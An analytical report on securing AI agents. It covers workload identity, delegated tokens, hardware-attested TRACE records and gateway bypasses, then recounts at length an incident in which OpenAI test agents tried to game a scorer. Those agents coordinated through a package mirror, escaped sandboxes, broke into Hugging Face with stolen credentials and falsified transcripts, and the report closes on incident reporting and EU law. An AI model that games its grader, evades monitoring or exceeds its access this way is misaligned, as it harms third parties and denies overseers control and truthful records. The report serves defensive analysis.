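The certificate expires after an hour by default, so a stolen copy soon stops working. SPIRE renews the certificate automatically. When two programs connect, each shows its certificate and proves it holds the matching private key.

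The strength of this proof depends on what the operator registered. If the registration lists only a namespace and a service account, anyone allowed to create pods with that account in that namespace can run different software under the agent's name. Adding a hash of the container image prevents this. A malicious package is harder to exclude, because a script running in the same container as the harness can also request a certificate from the helper and normally gets the same one. The operator can avoid this by running the harness outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does in its hosted service, and giving the sandbox no connection to the helper.

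A hundred copies of the coding agent also share one name unless the operator registers them separately. *GenAI Security* (Alvarez, 2026), a design for agent infrastructure, uses SPIFFE only to identify workloads and has separate components for agents and for people.

### One agent calls another for a developer

Suppose the coding agent suspects that the test fails because of a security flaw in a library. It asks a second agent, which the company's security team runs, to look up the library in a private list of unfixed flaws. The developer is allowed to see the flaws in her own project but not those in other teams' projects.

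With SPIFFE, the coding agent and the security agent can verify each other's identity. But the certificate doesn't show which developer the coding agent is working for, or whether she asked for anything. The company could add this information in several ways.

If the coding agent only stated the developer's name in its request, the security agent would have to trust the name without proof. A planted instruction might then get the coding agent to name a senior engineer with access to everything.

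It could instead forward the developer's own login token. That token is better evidence that she logged in, but the security agent could then use every permission it grants, and the logs would again show only the developer. Partly for this reason, MCP's authorization rules forbid servers from accepting a token meant for another service.

A safer method is token exchange, part of the OAuth family of login standards since 2020. The coding agent sends the developer's token and proof of its own identity to an authorization server. The server returns a new token that names the developer as the user and the coding agent as the one acting for her. The server can limit the token so that it works only with the security agent, and only for reading the flaws in one project. The security agent can then enforce the developer's limits and record both names.

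If the security agent calls a database, it has to exchange the token again. The new token can list every agent in the chain, but the standard requires the database to base its decision only on the user and the latest agent. Earlier agents are listed for information only. A company that wants to refuse requests that passed through an outside supplier's agent therefore needs its own rules.

Tokens also describe permissions rather than tasks. An agent allowed to read one project's flaws so it can fix a test could use the same permission to leak them. If the developer cancels the job, tokens already issued may keep working until they expire. If the two agents belong to different companies, SPIFFE lets the companies recognize each other's programs but doesn't settle what those programs may do. The companies also have to trust each other's authorization servers and agree on what each permission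 means.

Delegation is the main reason identity is harder than isolation. The kernel can block access to a file regardless of why a program requests it, but the security agent needs information about who made a request and, ideally, why. For now, each operator has to connect the agent's identity to the user's permissions.

### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE stands for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (hardware protection for data while a program is using it), contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research center in Abu Dhabi, as co-developers, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft's role as support.

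*TRACE v0.1*, the June 2026 preview of the specification, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. A record for the coding agent would have the same parts, and anyone checking it would have to take some information on trust or find it elsewhere.

| Part of the record | Content for the coding agent | What the checker still has to trust or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its SPIFFE name | That the operator registered the right program |
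| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | That the agent really used this model |
| Hardware | The type of chip and a measurement of the software | That the chip and its firmware are sound |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, and whether violations were blocked | What the rules say |
| Data | A label such as "confidential" | That someone labeled the data correctly |
| Tool use | The number of calls and a hash of the call log | That no call took another route |

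The record also describes how the software was built, includes a verification service's verdict, and links to an entry in a public log.

The project describes each field as "independently verifiable", which seems too strong for the field that identifies the model. The sample names one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic doesn't publish those weights, so an outsider could compare the hash only with one that Anthropic supplied. If the agent reaches the model over the internet, the customer's chip can't measure the model either. An open-weight model running on the customer's own protected hardware would be easier to check.

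### How the hardware signs and who verifies

The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted. The machine's administrator normally can't read or change what runs there. The processor can also attest to what is running. It hashes the program in memory and signs the hash with keys that trace back to the manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, according to *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. A verification service, run by a third party or the user, then checks the signed hash.

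TRACE's reference implementation is cMCP, a gateway for MCP calls. Like agentgateway, it checks each call against an operator's rules, but it can do so inside a TEE. *cMCP* (2026), the project's June description, says this matters because on an ordinary server an administrator could swap the rules after they were approved, and anyone with the signing key could write a false log afterward.

The process has four steps in the later version that AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes:

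1. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway calculates a hash of its code, rules and settings, and the hardware includes this in its signed report.
2. The gateway allows or blocks each call, or removes part of it. It logs the decision in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so that later changes are detectable.
3. At the end of the session, the gateway signs the record with a key that never leaves the protected memory.
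4. A verifier checks that the key belongs to genuine hardware, that the hash of the rules matches the approved version, and that the log is consistent.

The verifier could be an auditor, a customer or another company's agent. Once it has the record, it can check it without the operator's cooperation, but it must know the approved hash in advance. For the coding agent, the verifier could conclude that a particular gateway had loaded a particular set of rules, recorded, say, three calls, and allowed all of them.

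### The right software and rules, but the wrong action

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) that wide adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI agents "actually did". His statement combines three claims: that certain software ran, that certain rules were in place, and that the agent behaved well. Attestation can support only the first two.

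Suppose the rules allow the coding agent to open code reviews, and a planted instruction gets it to open one that contains a back door. The TRACE record would show the approved gateway, the approved rules and one permitted call. A company whose rules allowed everything would get an equally valid signature. Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, acknowledges in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that attestation "does not prove that the policy is the right policy". Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that the evidence doesn't show whether the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

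The first two claims have limits as well. cMCP's record covers the gateway but not the server that carries out the tool call, though the developers plan to add that coverage later. Like agentgateway, cMCP also misses any call that bypasses the gateway. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, by the developer of a different recording tool called AgentTrace, describes this problem. Hashes can show that nobody edited a log, but the log won't include a network request that bypassed the recorder.

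cMCP can also load rules without enforcing them. Its "advisory" mode logs a forbidden call and then lets it through, and its "silent" mode lets the call through without logging it. cMCP blocks forbidden calls by default, but the project's quick-start example uses advisory mode to make first experiments easier. A verifier should therefore check the mode field as well as the hash.

A measurement taken when the gateway starts doesn't change if an attacker exploits a flaw in the gateway an hour later. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, checking software at launch is well established, but methods for checking it throughout its run remain "largely undefined". By default, cMCP accepts a hardware report for up to 24 hours.

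A record like this would still be useful after an incident. If the coding agent merged its own change and the company insisted that a rule forbade it, an investigator could check whether that rule was loaded. If it was loaded, the agent probably found a way around the gateway, and the investigator could look there next. Ordinary logs are less helpful because the company being investigated controls them.

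### Who could require the evidence

The Linux Foundation can publish TRACE but can't make anyone produce a record. The record becomes a safeguard only when somebody refuses to deal with an agent that lacks one. A code host could refuse such agents, or a bank could require records in its supplier contracts. AgenTrust links cMCP to the EU AI Act's articles on logging and cybersecurity, but that is the project's own reading, and the article on logging doesn't mention hardware signatures. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, written for the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, has a level that rejects signing keys kept only in software, but meeting that level is voluntary.

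AI companies may have the strongest reason to ask for attested evidence of an agent's sandbox and its rules, because they usually can't see how customers confine their agents. They could ask for this evidence before granting access to their most capable models, much as OpenAI already vets users of some cybersecurity features. This would let an AI company apply its safety framework, to some extent, to systems it doesn't operate. No major AI company appears to require such evidence yet.

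It may be too early to require TRACE in particular. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes another format that partly overlaps with it. TRACE's governance is also unsettled. In June, its developers planned to submit it to AAIF. The Linux Foundation's August announcement originally said that CoSAI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of CoSAI.

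There is little sign so far that TRACE is in real use. Its software package had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but many were probably repeats. Siddique says the developers have tested the cMCP verifier with genuine hardware reports from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which shows that the verifier can read them but not that any company relies on the records. AgenTrust still calls cMCP a developer preview, and no production deployment seems to be documented. SPIFFE is much more established. Uber and Bloomberg, among others, use it for ordinary services, and an operator can give agents identities in the same way.

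The gateway's defaults have changed quickly, mostly for the better. In June, cMCP fell back to software mode if it found no suitable hardware. Now it won't start in that case unless the operator selects development mode, whose records are signed but include no hardware proof. However, it used to try AMD's and Intel's protected memory first, and outside Microsoft's cloud it now starts with a TPM, a security chip that can record measurements but doesn't encrypt a program's memory. AgenTrust rates the TPM's assurance as medium and the other two as high, so a machine that has both kinds of hardware may get the weaker protection unless the operator chooses which to use.

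### Chip makers and privacy

A verifier who doesn't want to trust the operator has to trust a chip maker instead. Only a few companies make suitable processors, and two of them, AMD and Intel, helped develop TRACE. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could produce false reports that looked genuine. Siddique points to TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted such keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

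TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, and an operator that owns its servers has that access. This is a problem because the evidence is supposed to convince people who distrust the operator. The evidence is more convincing when the operator rents machines from a large cloud provider, since the operator would then need the provider's help to tamper with them.

OPAQUE's business plans could concentrate trust further. Siddique proposes letting anyone produce records for free, while a commercial authority vouches for them at scale, as certificate authorities do for websites. He concedes that this would bring back some of the concentration an open format is meant to avoid, and that the largest company using a format tends to shape it to its own needs.

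Identifying every agent also creates information about people. Requests that name both the agent and its user add up to a detailed history of a developer's work. A TRACE record can also reveal information about the operator. The June sample contains only a count of tool calls and a hash, while later cMCP records list the tool, the type of data and the decision for each call. They leave out the content, but the list of tools alone may show an outsider that a hospital's agent opened a cancer database. The format from Birkholz and colleagues can hold much more, including messages and the model's reasoning. An operator could reduce the risk by giving agents short-lived names and keeping the link to each user in-house, although outside investigators would then need the operator's help again.

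Requiring this evidence would also disadvantage people who can't provide it. In 2023 Google proposed a way for websites to check visitors' browsers and devices, but dropped the plan after Mozilla and others objected that it could shut out people with unusual software. A similar requirement for agents would exclude most laptops, because AMD and Intel offer these memory protections mainly in server processors. A student who runs an open-weight model on an old desktop couldn't produce a hardware-signed record, even with a strict sandbox and well-written rules.

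## The Hugging Face break-in and the Open Secure AI Alliance

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents were OpenAI's, but neither company knew that yet. They had used leaked and stolen credentials, so there was no SPIFFE identity or anything similar to link them to their operator.

### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

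Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. It installed software packages through an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched them from outside for all the agents. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed there.

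Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

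The investigators also corrected OpenAI's (2026) initial account of July 21, which said the agents were after test solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found each answer, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

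The investigators took no payment, and they say they noted any important cuts OpenAI made to their text. But they didn't examine how OpenAI responded to the incident, so information about that response comes mostly from OpenAI's own report.

### What the agents reached, and who knew

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several Kubernetes clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also used leaked credentials for four accounts on other services.

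The break-in could have done more damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents altered public models or datasets. Most of their 17,600 actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agents ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, as the dates in its technical report show.

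| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After Artifactory crashes, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
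| July 6 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt copy online and tells JFrog about the flaw |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own research systems |
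| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses language models to sort security alerts, and several weak signals together pointed to an intrusion. It removed the agents and reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. When OpenAI called to have the credentials canceled, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

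### Which of the seven controls failed

OpenAI had some weakness in each of the seven control functions. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, but it was much better at detecting the attack and telling people about it.

| Function | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox | Agents got from a dataset worker to the machine underneath |
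| Network limits | These blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through Artifactory | Stolen credentials got the agents past some of them |
| Identity | Many agents shared one Artifactory login | Agents posed as users and as internal services |
| Permissions | Flaws in Artifactory let agents turn ordinary access into administrator rights | Credentials on a worker opened other systems |
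| Logging and monitoring | Alerts went off, but staff underestimated them | Monitoring caught the intrusion; the company has since made urgent alerts faster |
| Stopping and recovery | Staff let the test continue in June, and agents got out again within two days of the rebuild | Staff removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines |
| Incident reporting | The leaders responsible didn't grasp the significance of the message board | The company told the public within days |

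OpenAI's network limits stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly from the virtual machine it had taken over, but the agent got out through Artifactory instead. Blocking every outside address is of little use if an agent can use a trusted service to make the connection. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment.

Human decisions seem to have mattered at least as much as the technical gaps. By July 5, staff knew that agents had taken over a service meant only to supply packages, yet the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made it knowing what to look for. Staff had also received an alert in June and did not stop the test.

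Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if OpenAI kept separate records, but an investigator with only the transcripts might have been misled.

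### Did open-source defaults matter?

The agents got out mainly through previously unknown flaws in a company's product, rather than a permissive setting in a community project. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws in Artifactory. No default setting could have fixed flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had decided to give many agents the same login and to let agents in a hacking test use a service that could reach the internet.

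On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. They noticed that their machine ran a version of the Linux kernel with a recently published flaw, and they used the flaw to break out of a container. Kernel developers can fix such flaws, but the operator has to install the fixes.

The strongest case for blaming a default setting involves Kubernetes. In a cluster connected to Hugging Face's systems, agents started a privileged pod with access to the host machine. Kubernetes' "baseline" security level would have rejected the pod, but by default, new namespaces don't have the label that enforces it. Hugging Face added stricter admission controls afterward, which suggests that the earlier ones were too loose. But agents with full administrator rights could have removed the label. A stricter default would still probably have slowed them down and given the monitoring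 system another signal to detect.

Workers could also obtain temporary credentials from the cloud metadata server. Agent Sandbox blocks that server by default in sandboxes made from a template, but Hugging Face's workers were ordinary file-processing services. An operator might never think to put them in an agent sandbox, even though they handled material from strangers.

The failure therefore lay mostly in how OpenAI configured and supervised its tests. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security. OpenAI traced some of the behavior to training, where models had earned rewards for probing their surroundings and cheating. The behavior also depended on the harness and instructions. In a later experiment, models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure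 when OpenAI ran them with the harness and instructions it uses in ChatGPT.

### The alliance and its seven layers

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, six days after OpenAI's announcement. The alliance had more than 40 founding organizations, according to Converge Digest, and over 120 members by August 4, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and IBM.

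OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members of the alliance when it launched. Cawley (2026) wrote in the headline of *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that there was "no room for" them, while Muncaster (2026) used a more neutral headline, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. It's unclear whether Nvidia left them out or they declined to join. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in August, when Cybersecurity Dive called them the two companies with the most influence over AI issues.

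The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in early September. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation promised "neutral governance". The alliance's home page that month had a membership form but no charter showing who votes or how costs are shared. Members have offered existing work, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors, a format for storing models that is safer than pickle.

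The alliance's main argument is that "much of the AI safety conversation has focused on the model alone". In Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, the group divides an agent into seven layers. For the coding agent that installs a package to fix a failing test, they would work like this:

1. **Model and inference:** the model reasons about the failing test.
2. **Agent and context:** the agent makes a plan, remembers earlier steps and selects a tool.
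3. **Guest harness:** the harness requests permission to install the package.
4. **Policy, identity and governance:** separate software checks who is asking and applies rules, budgets and approvals.
5. **Enforcement:** the affected system allows the request, narrows it or blocks it.
6. **Containment and recovery:** the operator can isolate or stop the agent, remove its access and undo its changes.
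7. **Trusted foundation:** the hardware protects keys and provides evidence of what ran.

The claim about the safety debate is overstated. OpenAI and Anthropic already described sandboxes and monitoring in their safety documents, and the Frontier Model Forum had published advice on the whole agent a month before the alliance existed. The model's training also mattered in July. The claim is fairer about what customers get, because AI companies' frameworks leave most of these layers to whoever runs the agent.

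The word "guest" reflects a design choice. The Frontier Model Forum wants logging and enforcement in the harness, whereas the alliance has the harness ask other software for permission. An agent that took control of its harness would then still face the checks below it. However, operators have to connect more components, and the alliance can't make them do so. The alliance's stack also has no layer for telling outsiders when something goes wrong, although that is the purpose of its first proposal.

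### How SAFE would work

On August 4, alliance members published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, and asked for comments on GitHub. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. Companies would join voluntarily, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

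Members would have to report an incident if an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it lacked permission. They would also have to report some near misses. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," the drafters wrote. They added that a company must report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation.

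A report would go through these steps:

1. The member tells affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible risk that their data has leaked.
2. It sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days and preserves the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and permissions.
3. It publishes preliminary findings within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent this.
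4. It reports on its repairs within 90 days.
5. SAFE looks for failures that recur across reports and recommends controls. The Linux Foundation says these could include reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations.

The last step could make the most difference to people outside the alliance. If several reports showed agents escaping through package services, SAFE could publish a safe configuration, but a project such as Agent Sandbox would have to make it the default.

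OpenAI would probably have met most of these deadlines in July, counting from the day it recognized the agents as its own. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. But if the takeover of Artifactory discovered on July 5 had counted as a near miss, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due on July 9, two days before agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. SAFE might not have understood the danger in time.

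An even earlier report would have been more useful. On May 26, in an unrelated training run, OpenAI's agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. Under the draft, this would probably have counted as unauthorized access to another company's system, which OpenAI would have had to report to Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have reported it only if someone there had noticed, and it isn't clear that anyone knew about those credentials at the time.

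### What pilots have that AI companies don't

The drafters modeled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for pilots and others in American aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake to the system. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, and he flew into airspace he had been told to avoid. He filed the report because NASA protected his identity and could not punish him. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

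TinyFish (2026) compares the two systems point by point, and Accascina adds the difference in who can read the lessons.

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which neither regulates airlines nor runs one | The alliance |
| Reporter's identity | NASA returns the part of the form with the name and doesn't keep it | Removing identities is a goal, with no system for it yet |
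| Legal protection | The aviation regulator waives fines for unintentional violations reported within 10 days | None |
| Exceptions to protection | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders | Not applicable |
| Who can read the lessons | Anyone, through a database and bulletins | SAFE may publish some findings |

The most obvious problem is that the draft gives companies no legal protection. Regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, so the logs a company preserves for SAFE could become evidence against it. TinyFish expects companies to hold back information for this reason. Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams routinely exchange information about outside attackers, but it's harder for a company to report an attack by its own agent.

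Anonymity would also be harder to provide than for pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that can run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Anyone who read an account of the July incident with the names removed could probably guess the company.

Another weakness of the comparison is that NASA's system mainly collects mistakes and near misses, and its legal protection excludes accidents. An agent breaking into another company's production systems is closer to an accident. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to a flight recorder, but flight recorders mostly serve accident investigators, who are independent and don't rely on airlines to volunteer information. The falsified transcripts also show why an agent must not be able to tamper with the recorder. A log kept by software outside the harness, such as a gateway, would be a better candidate.

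METR has proposed something closer to an accident investigation. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would establish which safeguards were active, how the agent reasoned, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. They would also judge whether the developer's repairs would fix the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company. SAFE is much less demanding, which makes it easier to join but leaves the company largely in charge of explaining its own failure.

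Accascina doesn't object to industry leadership, but he wants public-interest institutions to help define incidents and design tests, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants lessons to be public by default. He worries that countries outside the founding group will otherwise have to accept categories chosen by companies close to the main AI markets. One reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see a plane without waiting for a report, whereas the public learns about AI incidents when companies choose to disclose them. In July, the victim was the main outsider who could see anything. Accascina conceded Flores's point but argued that a common record would still be better than none.

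SAFE was still a request for comments in early September, so companies had no agreed rules to follow.

### Who gains from open defenses

The alliance's members have a commercial interest in its argument. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Red Hat sells software for running them. The alliance says openly on its home page that when many organizations can adapt capable models, rivalry "extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". It has also asked policymakers to treat open AI security tools as a strategic asset, which would help the companies that sell products around them.

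The break-in gave Hugging Face a practical reason to want an open model. Its staff tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. The model helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Red Hat cites this as proof that open models were "critical to resolving the threat".

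The example supports a narrower conclusion, because Hugging Face needed a model that it could run privately and that wouldn't refuse the work, and being able to inspect the weights doesn't seem to have mattered. OpenAI later gave the company access to its program for vetted security users. Such a program could prevent refusals if a defender joins before an attack, but the defender would still have to send logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face acknowledged that attackers can also run open-weight models without anyone watching, and said its experience was not an argument against safety filters on hosted models.

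The case for open code is stronger in the layers around the model. Outsiders could read Agent Sandbox's code and find that an early version missed sandboxes waiting in warm pools. They had no such access to OpenAI's test environment, and had to rely on the company's report and a short investigation after the damage was done. Public code lets customers verify a default before they depend on it, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look.

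SAFE may also affect members and their competitors differently, even though the drafters want the same rules for open and proprietary systems. A company that hosts its model can discover from its logs that its agents have attacked someone. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what other people's copies do, so it would have few incidents to report unless the operators of those copies joined too. If SAFE counted incidents by model developer, open models could look safer than they are. With any such counts, SAFE would need to publish how many operators of each kind of model take part.

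## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the people who maintain the code

Joining SAFE is voluntary for companies, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires many software makers to report security failures. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. From December 2027, the Act will also require secure default settings. It places light duties on open-source foundations and none on most individual maintainers, so the main burden is on companies that sell products containing their code.

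Being responsible for software can mean having a legal duty, doing the work or taking the blame, and with open-source software these often fall to different people. The developer who wrote Agent Sandbox's default network policy fixed it when it turned out to miss sandboxes in warm pools. No user could have demanded the fix, since the licence disclaims any warranty. If the policy had failed at a bank, the bank would have had to repair the damage, and its customers would probably have blamed the bank.

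### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The Act covers software and hardware supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission says it covers open-source software only when that software is supplied this way. Each person's obligations then depend on their role.

Under the Act, a manufacturer develops a product, or pays someone else to, and markets it under its own name. A vendor that sells a Kubernetes distribution is a clear example. A company that gives software away to earn money from another service can also count.

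A steward is an organization, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards are typically foundations, such as the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* lists their duties. It is less clear how far the role extends to companies. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticizes the Commission for not exempting organizations that give a project only incidental support.

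The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project they don't control. Maintainers do have control, because they decide on development and releases, but the Act still doesn't apply to an individual maintainer who offers the software for free. The Commission explained this in guidance it adopted in July, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes. The guidance isn't legally binding, though national authorities will probably follow it.

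| | Manufacturer | Steward | Individual who contributes or gives software away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the software | Assess the risks, ship secure defaults and no known exploitable flaws | Write a policy that encourages secure development | No duty |
| Flaws found later | Fix them for at least five years in most cases | Encourage developers to fix them and share what they learn | No duty |
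| Reporting attacks | Within 24 hours | The same, but only for software it helps develop | Voluntary |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

The exemption for stewards originally covered only the smaller fines. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended it to the largest ones by changing "paragraphs 3 to 9" to "paragraphs 2 to 9". ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) adds that, according to the Act's introduction, countries should not impose other financial penalties on stewards either. Authorities can still demand to see a steward's security policy and ask for its help, but they have few ways to penalize it if it refuses.

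Some of these rules already apply:

- **June 11, 2026:** rules for the organizations that will check products.
- **September 11, 2026:** manufacturers' duty to report, which includes products already on the market.
- **December 11, 2027:** everything else, including secure defaults and all stewards' duties. Fines seem to start on this date too, although ComplexDiscovery notes that no authority has confirmed it.

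### What "secure by default" will change

The rule on defaults could matter most for agents, because it lets an authority challenge a permissive setting before anyone has exploited it. From December 2027, manufacturers have to sell products "with a secure by default configuration". What that requires depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a custom product. The Act doesn't specify individual settings, but a vendor that sells Kubernetes with the seccomp filter off and every kind of pod allowed would probably have to explain why that is safe enough.

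The Kubernetes project can keep both defaults as they are, because it gives its software away. According to Orrick, a company that sells one version of its software and offers a nearly identical one for free has a manufacturer's duties for the paid version and only a steward's for the free one. Users would then have a right to expect a secure default only in the version they pay for.

The rule might still improve the free version. A vendor that has to ship a strict default needs to find out which applications the default breaks, and fixing those problems upstream is easier than maintaining a separate version. Red Hat did much of this work when it turned on the seccomp filter in OpenShift, but the Kubernetes default did not change.

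Isolation software may also face stricter checks. The Act puts hypervisors and some container runtimes in a class of important products that normally need an outside assessment. Commercial versions of gVisor or Kata Containers could fall into this class. Manufacturers of open-source products can assess those products themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

Cloud services are mostly exempt. Orrick explains that the Act covers software that users run themselves, and generally not software that a provider runs for them. Google's managed version of Agent Sandbox and OpenAI's dots would therefore probably not have to meet the rule on defaults. NIS2, an EU law on network security, does cover cloud providers, but it regulates how they protect their services rather than the settings of each product.

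### A flaw in an agent sandbox

Suppose volunteers maintain an agent-isolation project hosted by a foundation. A European vendor packages it and sells it under its own name, and a bank runs its coding agents in the vendor's product. Because of a bug, some sandboxes start without their network policy. An attacker plants an instruction in a software package, and one of the bank's agents follows it and copies customer data to an outside server.

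The bank sends its logs to the vendor at 9 a.m. on a Monday. If the logs are reliable evidence of an attack through this bug, the vendor has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send an early warning and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send a fuller report. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The vendor must also tell affected customers. All reports go through a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which passes them to national response teams. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says companies have to fill in the form by hand for now.

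| | Must report the attack? | Must fix the bug? | Can authorities fine them under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainers | No | No | No |
| Foundation | From December 2027, if it helps develop the project | No, but it needs a policy for handling flaws | No |
| Vendor | Yes, already | Yes, in versions it sells from December 2027 | Yes, apparently from December 2027 |
| Bank | Not under this Act | No | No |

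From December 2027, the vendor will also have to tell the maintainers about the bug and share the code for any fix it has written. The maintainers don't have to accept the fix. They will probably review it and release a new version because other users need it too, but they would have no legal duty to do so and no claim to payment.

The foundation will probably have to report the attack if it employs people who work on the code, but it may not have to if it only holds the trademark and pays for the website. It would have a separate duty to report if attackers broke into systems it provides for development, such as a server that builds new releases.

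The bank has responsibilities too. ComplexDiscovery notes that a single event can also trigger both the EU's data protection law and DORA, its law on digital security in finance. The bank may therefore have to report the leak to other authorities, which may be able to fine it. It also has to install the vendor's update.

Three changes to the example would give different results:

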